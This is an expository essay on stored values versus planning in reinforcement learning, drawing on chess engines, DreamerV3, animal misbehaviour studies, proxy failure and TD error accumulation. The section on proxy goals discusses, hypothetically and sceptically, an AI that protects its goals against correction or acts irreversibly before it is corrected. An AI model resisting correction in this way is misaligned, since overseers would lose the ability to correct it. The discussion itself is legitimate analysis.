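In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested stored value more directly, using chess. They ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design. Each of these two played both with its value network alone and with a search of 400 simulations. They also tested the programs on 10,000 puzzles.

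| Program | Elo, values alone | Elo, with search | Puzzles solved, values alone | Puzzles solved, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |

A chess position averages about 30 legal moves, so a player without search scores about 30 positions per move. The versions with search ran about 13 times that many simulations and gained between 440 and 480 rating points, enough to win a little over 90% of the available points against the same programs without search. But Leela, using only its stored values, came within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero with search. Good stored values can make up for a good deal of look-ahead, at least against a program with weaker ones.

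Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks of their own to play without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the value of every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion values and took about 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time. Their largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero did with search. According to *Stop Regressing* (2024), smoothing the target values during training was enough to close that gap.

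The puzzle results overstate the network's strength, however. Its tournament rating was 2,299, about 170 points below AlphaZero with search and more than 400 below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. It is "searchless" only when it plays, because its values came from an enormous amount of search done beforehand. Look-up can also take a lot of computing. Ruoss and colleagues say their networks are too slow to be practical and would do badly in tournaments that limit computing.

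The network also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. If one move forces checkmate in three and another in five, both have a value of 100%, so their values give no basis for choosing the faster one. The network also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another, and sometimes the game ended in a draw. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by consulting Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. A discount factor below 1 in the training values would have given the faster mate a higher value, but a planner that searched far enough to find both mates could have just counted the moves.

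### Paying in training or paying at every move

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a learner can save by training for longer. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. He saved copies of the networks at different stages of training and had the 9×9 copies play with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. At a given playing strength, using ten times as much computing in training reduced the computing needed in play by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

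If the network stays the same size, a player that needs to search 512 positions could play as well by searching about 34 after ten times the training, or two or three after a hundred times. Jones was surprised that training and search could so easily replace each other, since he had expected search during play to need far less computing. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

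Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many decisions the learner will make. Let T be the cost of the original training and s the cost of search per move. Ten times the training costs an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of s on every move, so it pays for itself after

N = 9T ÷ (14s/15) ≈ 9.6 × T/s

moves. If training cost a million times as much as one searched move, the longer training would pay off after about 9.6 million moves. That is a lot for one chess player but not for a program that thousands of people use. The sum assumes that the game stays the same, because a change in the rules or the reward could force the learner to pay for its training again.

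The strongest chess programs still use both search and stored values. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 computer rating list with Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3,444. Both programs search, and both use neural networks to score the positions they reach. Stockfish's network is a fairly recent addition to a classical design. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as relying on traditional search and handcrafted evaluation, with support from a network. So engineers whose main aim is to win have kept the search and improved the stored values for the positions where it stops.

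### A critic at the edge of imagination

Outside board games, a program usually has to learn a model of its environment as well as its values. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in Nature in 2025) introduced DreamerV3, which learns both on more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings. It was the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a curriculum of easier tasks, although rewards along the way are sparse.

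DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. It then trains its actor and critic on sequences that the world model generates, each 16 steps long. A diamond can take far longer than 16 steps, so the program adds the critic's estimate at the end of the sequence to the rewards predicted along the way. Hafner and colleagues calculate the target by working backwards:

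R(t) = r(t) + γ[(1 − λ)v(t) + λR(t + 1)]

At the last step, R is the critic's value v. (The full formula also includes a term for the chance that the episode has ended.) The setting λ, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the critic's estimates along the way and the rest of the imagined sequence. At λ = 1, the program uses the critic only at the end, like the rat that planned two steps and then looked up the value of a chamber.

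DreamerV3's critic estimates most of the return that the system tries to maximize. The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward of 1 at every step would have a total discounted value of about 333. The first 16 steps would contribute less than 16, and the other 95% would have to come from the critic. The critic also learns partly from its own predictions, so its errors can feed back into its training. Hafner and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the critic close to a slowly changing average of its earlier versions.

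DreamerV3's actor chooses actions directly, without looking ahead. Murphy calls this *background planning* because the program uses its model during training instead of at the moment of choice. An earlier program, PlaNet, did plan at the moment of choice. Using the model in training means DreamerV3 needs less experience in the real environment, and storing the results means it needs less computation when it acts. However, the actor won't respond to new information about the reward until further training has changed it.

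Researchers who use the method still accept the short horizon. *Dream to Fly* (2025), which trains a drone to fly from camera images, again uses imagined sequences of 16 steps, a length chosen to balance the amount of computation against the need to capture longer-term effects. According to a survey, *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), the value network makes planning over a limited horizon less short-sighted. *DiffDreamer* (2026), which is also about flying drones, still treats DreamerV3, including its critic, as representative of programs that learn from a world model.

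### What people look up, and what they consider at all

People also combine planning with stored value. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which people made two choices in a row. Each option in the first choice usually led to one second stage and occasionally to the other. Suppose someone's first choice led to the less likely stage, and they won a reward there. A person relying on stored action values would repeat that choice because reward followed it, while a planner would switch because the other option leads to that stage more often. Participants' behaviour fitted a mixture of the two, and people differed widely in how much they planned. When they had to do a demanding second task at the same time, they relied mainly on stored values, which supports the idea that people use them to save mental effort.

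In another experiment, people practised choosing within four pairs of options until they knew them well, and also learned to plan through a three-step tree of choices. They then chose between a familiar pair and part of the tree. Brain scans showed that activity in the putamen varied with the values of the familiar options, while activity in the caudate varied with the planned values. Activity in a third region varied with the value of the chosen option, whether it was familiar or planned. This suggests that the brain can compare a value it has just worked out with one it has stored, as a program must when its search ends in stored values. However, the scans show only that activity varied with these values, not how the brain compared them.

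Before people can plan, they need a goal and some options, and stored value seems to help supply both. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris (2015) tested its effect on goals with a game in which each action usually led to one of two coloured places. Occasionally it led to a third place instead. This was equally likely for every action, so a reward there was no reason to prefer any of them. In the next round, players chose between different actions that usually led to the same two coloured places. Players who had been rewarded in the third place were more likely to aim again for the coloured place they had aimed for before, even though reaching it now took a different action. Neither careful planning nor values stored only on single actions would produce this. The players seem to have stored value on the goal and then planned how to reach it.

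Adam Morris and colleagues (2021) studied which options come to mind when people make a decision. People tended to think of options that had been valuable in the past, even when past value was irrelevant to the decision. They then chose among those few options based on what mattered for the decision. For example, someone looking for a restaurant open on a Monday might think only of favourite restaurants and then check their opening hours.

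This kind of filtering can save more computation than a cut-off does. With 100 possible actions at each step, a three-step search has a million paths, but keeping only the four most promising actions at each step reduces that to 64. AlphaGo's search saved computation in a similar way by concentrating on moves its network gave a high probability. The risk is that a good option with a low stored value never enters the search. A planner that overrates a chamber will go there and discover the mistake, but it may never discover that an option it left out was good.

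### Whether cheaper computing would make stored value unnecessary

Stored values save computation, and faster computers do little to reduce the need for them, because the number of paths to work through grows exponentially with depth. With four options per step, a thousand times as much computing lets a program look only five steps further ahead, because 4^5 is about 1,000. In chess, with about 30 moves per position, the same increase adds only two steps. For DreamerV3 to imagine 333 steps ahead and try four options at each, it would need about 10^200 paths, which no improvement in hardware will make feasible.

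With better search methods, a chess engine can look further ahead, but it still has to stop somewhere and score the position. Engines skip lines of play that cannot affect the decision, which in the best case doubles the depth they can reach with the same computing. A thousandfold increase in computing would then add about four moves instead of two.

The objection holds for small problems. On the grid with 81 endpoints, a planner can check every one, and a program called MoHex can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9. But Jones found that the training needed for perfect play in Hex grew about sevenfold with each increase in board size. If the trend continued beyond the boards he tested, a thousand times as much computing would extend his learners' perfect play from 9×9 boards to about 12×12.

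Cheaper computing also makes it cheaper to train good stored values. In Jones's experiments, a player trained with ten times as much computing could match an opponent that used about 15 times as much on search. A designer with more computing would therefore have a reason to use some of it to train better stored values, even if the program also searched further ahead.

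## The case against: a stored value does not record what it was for

More training can make stored values more accurate, but only for the conditions in which the learner trained. When those conditions change, the learner can't tell from a stored value alone that the value is now wrong. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, trace this weakness to the same feature that means using stored values takes little computation. Each value reduces all the later consequences of an action or situation to a single quantity, "divorced from the outcomes themselves".

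A value of 0.5, for example, could come from half a pellet of food every time, a whole pellet half the time, or a sip of water that the animal likes half as much as a pellet. If the animal goes off pellets, the first two values should fall and the third should stay where it is, but all three are the same number. The critics' argument starts from this point:

1. A stored value is one number. It contains no record of which outcome it came from, or of the steps in between.
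2. So when the outcome or one of the steps changes, the number stays the same until the learner meets the predictor again and gets less than it expected.
3. Until then, the learner uses the number to decide what to approach, and to train the values of earlier predictors.
4. The learner will therefore sometimes pursue a predictor that no longer leads to anything it wants.

### How an outdated value spreads

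The two-cue chain illustrates the third premise. Suppose a rat has been trained on the sequence of cue A, cue B and food until both cues have a value of 1. The learning rate is still 0.1, and delay still makes no difference. The experimenter now replaces the food with something worth 0 to the rat.

On the next trial, the step from A to B produces an error of 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so A keeps its full value. B's value falls to 0.9 when the worthless food arrives. A's value starts to fall one trial later, and more slowly than B's.

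A second rat has had the same training, but from the swap on it gets a new cue, C, instead of A.

| Trials since the swap | B | A (first rat) | C (second rat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

C's value climbs to 0.39 although nothing the rat wanted has ever followed C. C gets this value from B, by the same process that lets a learner judge a new corridor from what it already knows about the chamber at the end. This process reduces the data a learner needs when B's value is right, but when B's value is out of date, it gives value to cues that have never predicted reward. All these values fall back towards 0, though, if the trials continue.

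### Three ways a chip can let its owner down

The table would look the same if the food had stopped coming, but what the learner could do about a failure depends on its cause. For example, a chimpanzee might have learned, like Wolfe's, to exchange white poker chips for grapes.

In the first case, the outcome loses its worth. The chimpanzee falls ill after eating grapes in its home cage and no longer wants them. It can still exchange chips for grapes, and a learner that looked up a chip's stored value would keep working for chips. Experimenters test for this with outcome devaluation. Because the change is in the chimpanzee's tastes, a learner could partly protect itself by storing separate values for needs such as food and water, and ignoring the food values when it was full. This would not help with an aversion to grapes alone unless the learner also stored the value of grapes separately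 from that of other food.

In the second case, the predictor stops leading to the outcome. The chimpanzee likes grapes as much as ever, but the vending machine no longer takes chips. The chimpanzee can't tell this from its appetite, so it has to try the machine or watch another chimpanzee try.

In the third case, the chimpanzee finds white chips in another building, where there has never been a machine. The stored value is still correct where the chimpanzee learned it, but it is too high here. More experience won't fix this if the learner uses one number for both buildings. If it finds half its chips in each, the value will settle at about 0.5, which is too low for the building with the machine and too high for the other. The misleading web page caused the same error, and the remedy is to tell the two situations apart. Researchers have used the platform game CoinRun to test programs for this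 failure.

### Means that come to feel like ends

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI designed to work like the human brain, makes a broader version of the argument. He thinks people's brains attach value to plans and ideas as well as to cues, and that a thought can have high value because it is useful or because its object is good in itself. He writes that "the computation looks the same" in either case.

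His example is his own phone. When he first had a smartphone, he would take it out because he wanted to check Twitter, and taking it out had no particular appeal in itself. After enough repetitions, reaching for the phone acquired value of its own, and he started doing it without knowing why.

According to Byrnes, credit for a reward goes to whatever the person is thinking about when the reward arrives, so it can go to the wrong thing. Somebody who wins a prize while wearing lucky underwear might credit the underwear instead of hard work. If the underwear then seems to predict each new prize, the prizes stop being surprising, so there is no prediction error to learn from and hard work gains no credit. Byrnes relates this to *blocking*, in which an animal learns little about a second cue because a first one already predicts the reward. The underwear never led to the prizes, but the learner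 has no reason to stop crediting it while they keep coming.

The evidence here is mostly introspection, and the phone habit formed while Twitter was still there to check. The brain scans that Dolan and Dayan describe only partly support Byrnes, because activity in some regions differed between familiar and planned values. But even that difference does not record which reward a value came from.

### What a planner would notice

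The main reply is that a learner with a good model of the world can notice when a means has stopped working. A chimpanzee that knows the machine is broken, and thinks as far ahead as the grapes, will work out that a chip no longer gets it any grapes, without using the chip's stored value.

Byrnes answers that knowledge does not automatically change stored values. He has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, imagining taking it leaves him more or less unmoved, because reading about a drug doesn't train his values as taking it would. In his account, stored values determine which plans appeal to a person, even when the person knows better. However, the cocaine example shows a value that is too low, and the argument depends on values that stay too high. The example also doesn't show that a person who thought through every consequence would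 still go by the stored value.

The reply also fails if the planner stops at the chip and looks up its stored value, as the rat did with the chamber whose sugar supply had been disconnected.

Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain has both systems and relies on whichever is more certain about a given action. In their simulations, the planner's estimates were more certain early in training, because it can apply each new experience to its whole model at once. But they assumed that every step of search adds some error, so after long training on a simple task, stored values were more certain for actions further from the reward. The chimpanzee's case is similar, since earning a chip is a well-practised action some way from the grape. Putting the chimpanzee off grapes doesn't make the stored value less certain, because certainty here depends on past experience and on how much the learner expects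 the world to change in general. A system that chose by certainty could therefore keep relying on the outdated value.

Others reply that experience will correct the mistake even if planning doesn't. A child who eats too many sweets and feels sick will want fewer next time. A learner clever enough to value something many steps from reward should also be able to learn the signs that the reward won't follow. Byrnes accepts that values change this way, but he worries that a powerful AI could do something irreversible first. An animal chasing a worthless token usually loses little by finding out that it is worthless.

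### Pigs that would not bank their coins

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reports striking cases of animals pursuing the wrong thing. Keller and Marian Breland were commercial trainers who had by then trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for shows, shop displays and television. They found that trained behaviour often broke down, and in similar ways.

They trained a pig to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and fed it after every four or five. At first the pig worked quickly. Over the following weeks, it began to drop each coin on the way, root at it, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pig hungrier made the problem worse. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

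A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. About a fifth of the chickens the Brelands trained to peck plastic capsules off a slide for food began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

The coins look like proxy goals, but none of the three failures had occurred. The pig wanted food, and banking the coins still led to it. The basic TD rule doesn't predict this behaviour either. If delayed reward counts for less, a coin in the bank has a higher value than a coin on the ground because it is closer to the food, so a TD learner should carry the coin to the bank.

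Breland and Breland called the behaviour *instinctive drift* because they thought the animals were drifting towards what their species do instinctively with food. Pigs root for it, and raccoons rub and wash it. Their reports are trainers' descriptions of a few cases picked from many, without comparison groups, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is or what part the learned value of the coins played in it.

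### When a correct value produces the wrong action

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) gives a mathematical account of such cases. Its main example comes from experiments with pigeons. If a key lights up just before food arrives, pigeons start pecking the key, although the food comes whether they peck or not. In a 1969 experiment, the birds lost the food on any trial in which they pecked. They pecked less than before but did not stop, so they missed food they could have had.

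In the model, a bird learns three numbers. The first, v, is the average reward on a trial when the key lights up. The other two are the value of holding back, q_N, and the value of pecking, q_G. A bird that relied only on what it had learned about its actions would compare q_N with q_G and hold back. Dayan and colleagues add a built-in push towards pecking that is equal to v, and a weight ω, between 0 and 1, that sets how much control this push has. The probability that the bird holds back is

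p = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(q_N − q_G) − ωv])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. The constant μ sets how strongly the bird favours the action with the higher score.

Holding back always brings food and pecking never does, so q_N eventually reaches 1 and q_G stays at 0. The bird gets food exactly when it holds back, so v settles at the same number as p. Putting these values into the equation with μ = 5, as in their simulations, gives the share of trials on which the bird eats:

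| Weight on the built-in push (ω) | Trials with food |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 1 | 24% |

A bird that chose at random would eat on half the trials, so when the weight is above two-thirds, the bird does worse than chance. It never stops eating completely, because the push to peck weakens as food becomes rarer. The bird then holds back more often, earns food again and restores some of the key's value, so the pecking can continue indefinitely.

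After training, the stored value v in this model is up to date. It equals the average reward that follows the light, and the learner has also learned that pecking earns nothing. The learner still loses the food because a high value triggers approach, whatever the result. This is a real drawback of valuing predictors, but it depends on a built-in response rather than on forgetting what the value was for, and a program has that response only if its designer includes it.

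Dayan and colleagues also simulated a maze of 8 by 12 squares. Food lay just inside a fence, and a light previously paired with food was somewhere else. The simulated animal went to the food when the built-in push had a small weight, but with a large weight the light drew it from almost anywhere in the maze. They expected the animal to head for the food after reaching the light, which would make the light a detour and not a new goal. They argue that the two systems can value the same things and still favor different actions. For instance, an animal will learn to press a lever that turns on a light, and will also walk up to the light when it comes on.

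Dayan and colleagues suggest that planning may make the urge to approach easier to suppress, because a planner explicitly works out the harm that approaching would do. They compare this with willpower. When the urge and the learned action both depend on stored values, the two compete on equal terms, so misbehaviour should increase as habit takes over from planning. That would fit the Brelands' pigs, which worked well at first and got worse over several weeks. But in 2006 this was a prediction, and they proposed brain-lesion experiments to test it.

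### Pressure on a proxy

If a city pays rat catchers for each tail they bring in, it may end up with more rats. In the University of Bonn's account (2023), people soon saw rats running about without tails, presumably because the catchers had released them to breed, and some people set up rat farms. The story illustrates what John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) call *proxy failure*. They argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that rewarding or selecting for an imperfect measure of a goal creates a pressure that tends to make the measure worse, and they find versions of this in neuroscience, economics and ecology.

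A stored value can be wrong without any such pressure, just because it is old. But a learner creates a similar pressure when it searches for the option with the highest stored value, because it is more likely to pick an option whose value is inflated. The more options it compares, the more it will overrate the one it picks. Suppose every option is really worth 0.5, and the stored values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest stored value will average about 0.65 among 10 options and about 0.82 among 1,000.

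The learner has an advantage over the city because it lowers the value of an overrated option after trying it and getting less than it expected, whereas the rat catchers had an incentive to keep the city paying. John and colleagues themselves note that proxy failure is often only partial, and according to the University of Bonn account, the pressure need not make a measure useless.

In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, a commentary on the article, Ainslie (2024) questions how anyone can tell a failed proxy from an ordinary goal. He argues that addictions and healthy choices depend on the same reward process and differ only in their timing. An addictive proxy produces a temporary preference. If the preference were stable, it would differ from a normal goal only in its eventual effect on evolutionary fitness, and people often have good reasons to ignore that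 effect. Birth control, for example, can improve people's lives while reducing their number of offspring.

Ainslie also thinks a proxy can become a goal in its own right, without predicting any external reward. One of his examples is a buyer's belief that Matisse painted their picture. This is a problem for the critics' argument, which assumes the learner ought to want the original outcome. A program's reward signal or an animal's hunger gives a fairly clear standard for what the learner ought to want. But if someone took up stamp collecting to please a grandparent and still enjoys it forty years later, the original reason is gone and nothing seems wrong.

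### What would make a proxy goal last

The argument does show that a stored value can outlast the reason for it. How long it lasts depends on how fast the learner learns and how often it encounters the predictor. At a learning rate of 0.1, a value of 1 falls below 0.3 after the expected reward fails to arrive 12 times. At a rate of 0.5, it takes only two. A chimpanzee that never sees another chip may value chips highly for the rest of its life, but this does it no harm. If it pursues chips and gets nothing for them, each failure lowers the value it stores. Pursuit of a worthless predictor therefore tends to fade, and a proxy goal lasts only if something else prevents this.

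Learning may have stopped. A program that no longer updates its values after training will keep them however often the predictor fails. Or reward may still occasionally follow the predictor, as it did with the pigeons' lit key. The learner might also blame the failure on something else. For example, a chimpanzee could conclude that one machine is broken and keep saving chips for the next. Or the tendency to approach the predictor may be built in, so that its results don't change it. In each case, planning must also fail to correct the behavior, either because the learner doesn't know about the change or because it doesn't look far enough ahead.

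Protecting a proxy goal against correction requires still more of a learner. A learner that only looks up values doesn't consider how those values might change. Byrnes argues that a planner judges every plan by its current values, including a plan to change them. If it wants something about the distant future, it will tend to reject a change that would stop it from wanting that. But he adds that not all desires are about the distant future (an agent might want to be virtuous, for instance), and that most people accept changes in their desires within limits.

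A learner would resist correction only if it wanted the predictor to be there in the future, foresaw that correction would end its pursuit of the predictor, had a way to interfere, and had no stronger desire that favoured accepting the change. A rat that keeps pressing a disconnected lever provides no evidence of any of these conditions.

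## The case for crossing long delays without stored values

Some researchers object to stored values even where the environment never changes, because they think passing value back one step at a time is a poor way to learn over a long delay. An error in a value near the reward can spread to every value before it, and a longer chain leaves more room for error. Their alternatives include following a recorded path for many steps before consulting a stored value, crediting actions based on the final outcome, and searching backwards from a reward for its cause.

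### How small errors add up

In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) work out how errors grow over a horizon of H steps. They define the error at each step as the current stored value minus both the reward and the next stored value, which is the TD error with its sign reversed. If rewards are not discounted for delay and the learner knows the final state's value, the error in any state's stored value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end.

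Suppose three steps each bring a reward of 1, so the true values are 3, 2 and 1, but the learner has stored 3.3, 2.2 and 1.1. The first one-step error is 3.3 − 1 − 2.2, or 0.1, and the other two are also 0.1. The first state's value is too high by 0.3, the sum of the three errors.

Programs usually train by reducing the *TD loss*, the average squared one-step error. Here the loss is 0.01, and it would still be 0.01 on a chain of 10,000 steps with errors of the same size. The early values can therefore be inaccurate even when the training loss is low.

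How far off they are depends on how the errors combine. If the errors are random, average zero and are at most weakly related to each other, many of them cancel, and the typical error at the start is roughly

√(H × TD loss)

With a loss of 0.01, this is 1 for a horizon of 100 steps and 10 for a horizon of 10,000. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Steps | Random errors | All errors in the same direction | Random errors, with discount factor 0.995 |
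|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |

Errors could all have the same sign if, for instance, every reward were negative and a network kept all its values too close to zero. A learner with a separate table entry for every state can eventually eliminate the one-step errors, leaving none to add up. But Xu and colleagues expect errors to remain when a program uses a neural network or stops training early.

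Discounting limits the build-up by reducing the weight of distant errors, but it also reduces the weight of distant rewards. At a discount factor of 0.995, a reward 1,000 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight, so the learner avoids the problem of long delays mostly by ignoring the rewards that follow them.

A large error in value also doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. The inflated value of the junction, for example, left the comparison between the two corridors correct. Errors do harm when they differ between the options, and only an experiment can show how often they do.

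### A billion recorded steps

Park, Frans and colleagues tested this with a simulated combination lock in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). The lock has a row of states with two possible actions in each. One moves the program forward and the other sends it back to the start. The program receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches the end, so it has to learn the right action for every state.

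One experiment compared two versions of DQN, a standard program that uses a neural network to store action values. The first version's target used the stored value of the next state, while the second's added up the rewards over 64 recorded steps before using a stored value. With 4,096 states, value has to pass through 4,096 links in the first version and 64 in the second. The square-root formula predicts that, at the same loss, the second version's error at the starting state will be one-eighth as large.

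As the lock got longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster than the other version's. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's value estimates were much less accurate, and their errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all. This is good evidence that accumulated error can lead to worse choices as well as inaccurate values.

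Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison. On data without mistakes, the one-step version's error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. For a fixed loss, the square-root formula predicts less than a threefold increase, and even errors that all fell in the same direction would produce only an eightfold increase. The one-step errors must therefore have become larger as well as more numerous, possibly because the programs received a million updates at every length even though value had further to travel on the longer locks.

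Park and colleagues also tested four standard methods on simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. Each task required moving cubes with a robot arm, solving a light-switching puzzle or steering a humanoid body through a maze. All four methods failed completely on the hardest task, which involved eight cubes. A network about 35 times larger, which took eight days to train, did not solve that task either.

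TD learning alone does not explain this failure. One of the four methods imitates the recorded actions and stores no values, and another learns values without TD, yet both also failed on the eight cubes. Park and colleagues found that a program had little or no success there unless it split its decisions into two levels, first choosing an intermediate goal and then choosing actions to reach it. For this task, the difficulty of choosing actions for a distant goal seems to have mattered at least as much as the difficulty of passing value back.

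A clearer test of value learning compares two versions of one method with the same network size and objective, one of which takes its targets from several steps ahead. That version did substantially better on many of the tasks. The best method overall, SHARSA, uses longer value steps and makes decisions at two levels, and it was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks. It still stores values, since it samples several intermediate goals and picks the one with the highest value. Park and colleagues say that such methods only reduce the accumulation of error, and they leave open whether a program could avoid TD learning completely.

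### Long steps bring in other people's mistakes

A program that learns from recordings has to learn from somebody else's actions. If the recorded path to a reward includes a pointless detour, a target that spans the detour lowers the estimated value of the earlier states, even though the program would never take that detour itself. A one-step target avoids this because it includes only one recorded step, then uses the stored value of what the program itself would do next.

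Xu and colleagues combine the two problems in one approximate formula. If each target covers n steps, the squared error at the start is about

(H/n) × TD loss + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

where A is the average amount lost by following a recorded action instead of the program's own choice. The first term shrinks as n grows because there are fewer links, and the second term grows because each target includes more of the recorded mistakes. For a horizon of 1,000 and a loss of 0.01 in every case, the formula gives these errors:

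| Steps per target | No recorded mistakes | Average loss of 0.001 per action | Average loss of 0.01 per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

A long step removes most of the error when the recordings are good, but triples the error when they are worse. Recorded mistakes all push the value in the same direction, so they don't cancel as random errors do. The quality of a recording can also vary from one action to the next, so a single step length won't suit the whole recording.

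The method that Xu and colleagues propose, HQL, decides separately for each recorded action. It samples a few alternative actions from a model that imitates the recordings, and asks the critic to value them all. If the recorded action does at least as well as the best alternative, the target continues through it. Otherwise, the target stops and uses a stored value:

target(t) = r + γV(s′) + γc[target(t + 1) − Q(s′, a′)]

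Here Q(s′, a′) is the value stored for the next recorded action, and c is 1 if the program accepts that action and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there is no immediate reward or discounting, and V(s′) and Q(s′, a′) are both 5. The next action's own target is 8 because it led to something better than expected. If the program accepts the action, the earlier target becomes 5 + (8 − 5), or 8, so one update carries the increase back two steps. If the program rejects it, the earlier target stays at 5.

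HQL was tested on six groups of simulated maze and robot tasks, learning first from recordings alone and then from a million steps of its own experience. It finished with an average success rate of 74%, compared with 49% for the best plain TD method, which used eight-step targets. A version that considered the same 16-step stretches but never cut them did worst on average. Treating short sequences of actions as single decisions raised HQL's result to 81%.

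On a second set of tasks lasting up to 5,000 steps, HQL with grouped actions reached 82%, compared with 53% for targets of 100 steps and 46% for targets of 200. That comparison used only one training run per task, so the exact margins may change with more runs.

HQL won while still moving most value back one step at a time. In the six groups of tasks, 77% of its targets covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six, although 16 were available. Xu and colleagues think the gain comes from choosing which targets to extend. They compared their rule with no cutting and with softer forms of cutting, but not with random cutting at the same rate. With four alternatives per decision, a recorded action no better or worse than the rest would pass the rule about one time in five, which is close to the 23% of targets that HQL extended. Some of the gain could therefore come from having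 mostly short targets and a few longer ones, regardless of how they are chosen.

Both papers make a good case for shortening the chain, but neither removes stored values from the program. HQL relies on them to decide which actions to trust, so errors in the critic can lead it to extend the wrong targets.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

An earlier approach tries to remove the delay. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) argues that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. The proof assumes that all stored values start at 0, the only reward comes at the end, and the learning rate is below 1.

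The two-cue chain met these conditions, and cue A's first gain was 0.01, the square of the 0.1 learning rate. In a chain of ten cues, the first cue would gain nothing until trial ten, when it would gain 0.1 to the power of ten, or one ten-billionth of the reward.

However, a tiny first update does not mean that learning takes exponentially long. Later cues keep gaining value, so later updates are much larger. When a learner follows the same chain on every trial at a learning rate of 0.1, the first cue reaches half its true value as follows:

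| Cues in the chain | First gain in the first cue | Trials to reach half by TD | Trials to reach half by Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 17 | 7 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 97 | 7 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 997 | 7 |

TD learning is far slower than Monte Carlo on a long chain, but the number of trials it needs grows only in proportion to the chain's length. Arjona-Medina and colleagues set this simple case aside and consider learners that take random paths, which may not return to the same states often. They also cite earlier work that found learning to be exponentially slow when the learning rate falls with each update so that all past samples count equally. The theorem gives only the size of the first update, and they infer from it that the number of updates is exponential.

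A common remedy is to keep a memory of recently visited states, so that one surprise can update them all. But this memory also fades exponentially. If it keeps 90% of its strength at each step, a state 50 steps back receives about 0.5% of the update.

RUDDER trains a network with a memory on completed episodes to predict the final reward from everything that has happened so far. It then gives each step a new reward equal to the change in the prediction. For example, a player might have to find a key and, 100 steps later, open a door for a reward of 1. The prediction might start at 0.2, jump to 0.8 when the player picks up the key, and reach 1 when the door opens. The player then receives 0.6 immediately for picking up the key, nothing for walking to the door, and 0.2 for opening it. These rewards and the initial 0.2 add up to the original reward of 1.

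If the predictions are perfect, no step changes the reward a learner should expect later, so the learner can judge an action by the average reward that immediately follows it. RUDDER makes up for any prediction errors with a correction at the end of the episode, so each episode keeps its original total reward and the best policy stays the same.

This removes bootstrapping but still assigns value to a predictor, because RUDDER in effect turns a stored prediction into a reward. If the door were removed, picking up the key would still bring a reward of 0.6 until the network learned otherwise. A correction of −0.8 at the end would bring the total back to 0, but a learner that judged each action by its immediate reward would still favor picking up the key.

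In three small artificial tasks, RUDDER learned significantly faster than competing methods at every delay tested, and its advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. In one task, the agent could run away from a bomb for a small immediate reward or try to defuse it for a large but uncertain reward at the end.

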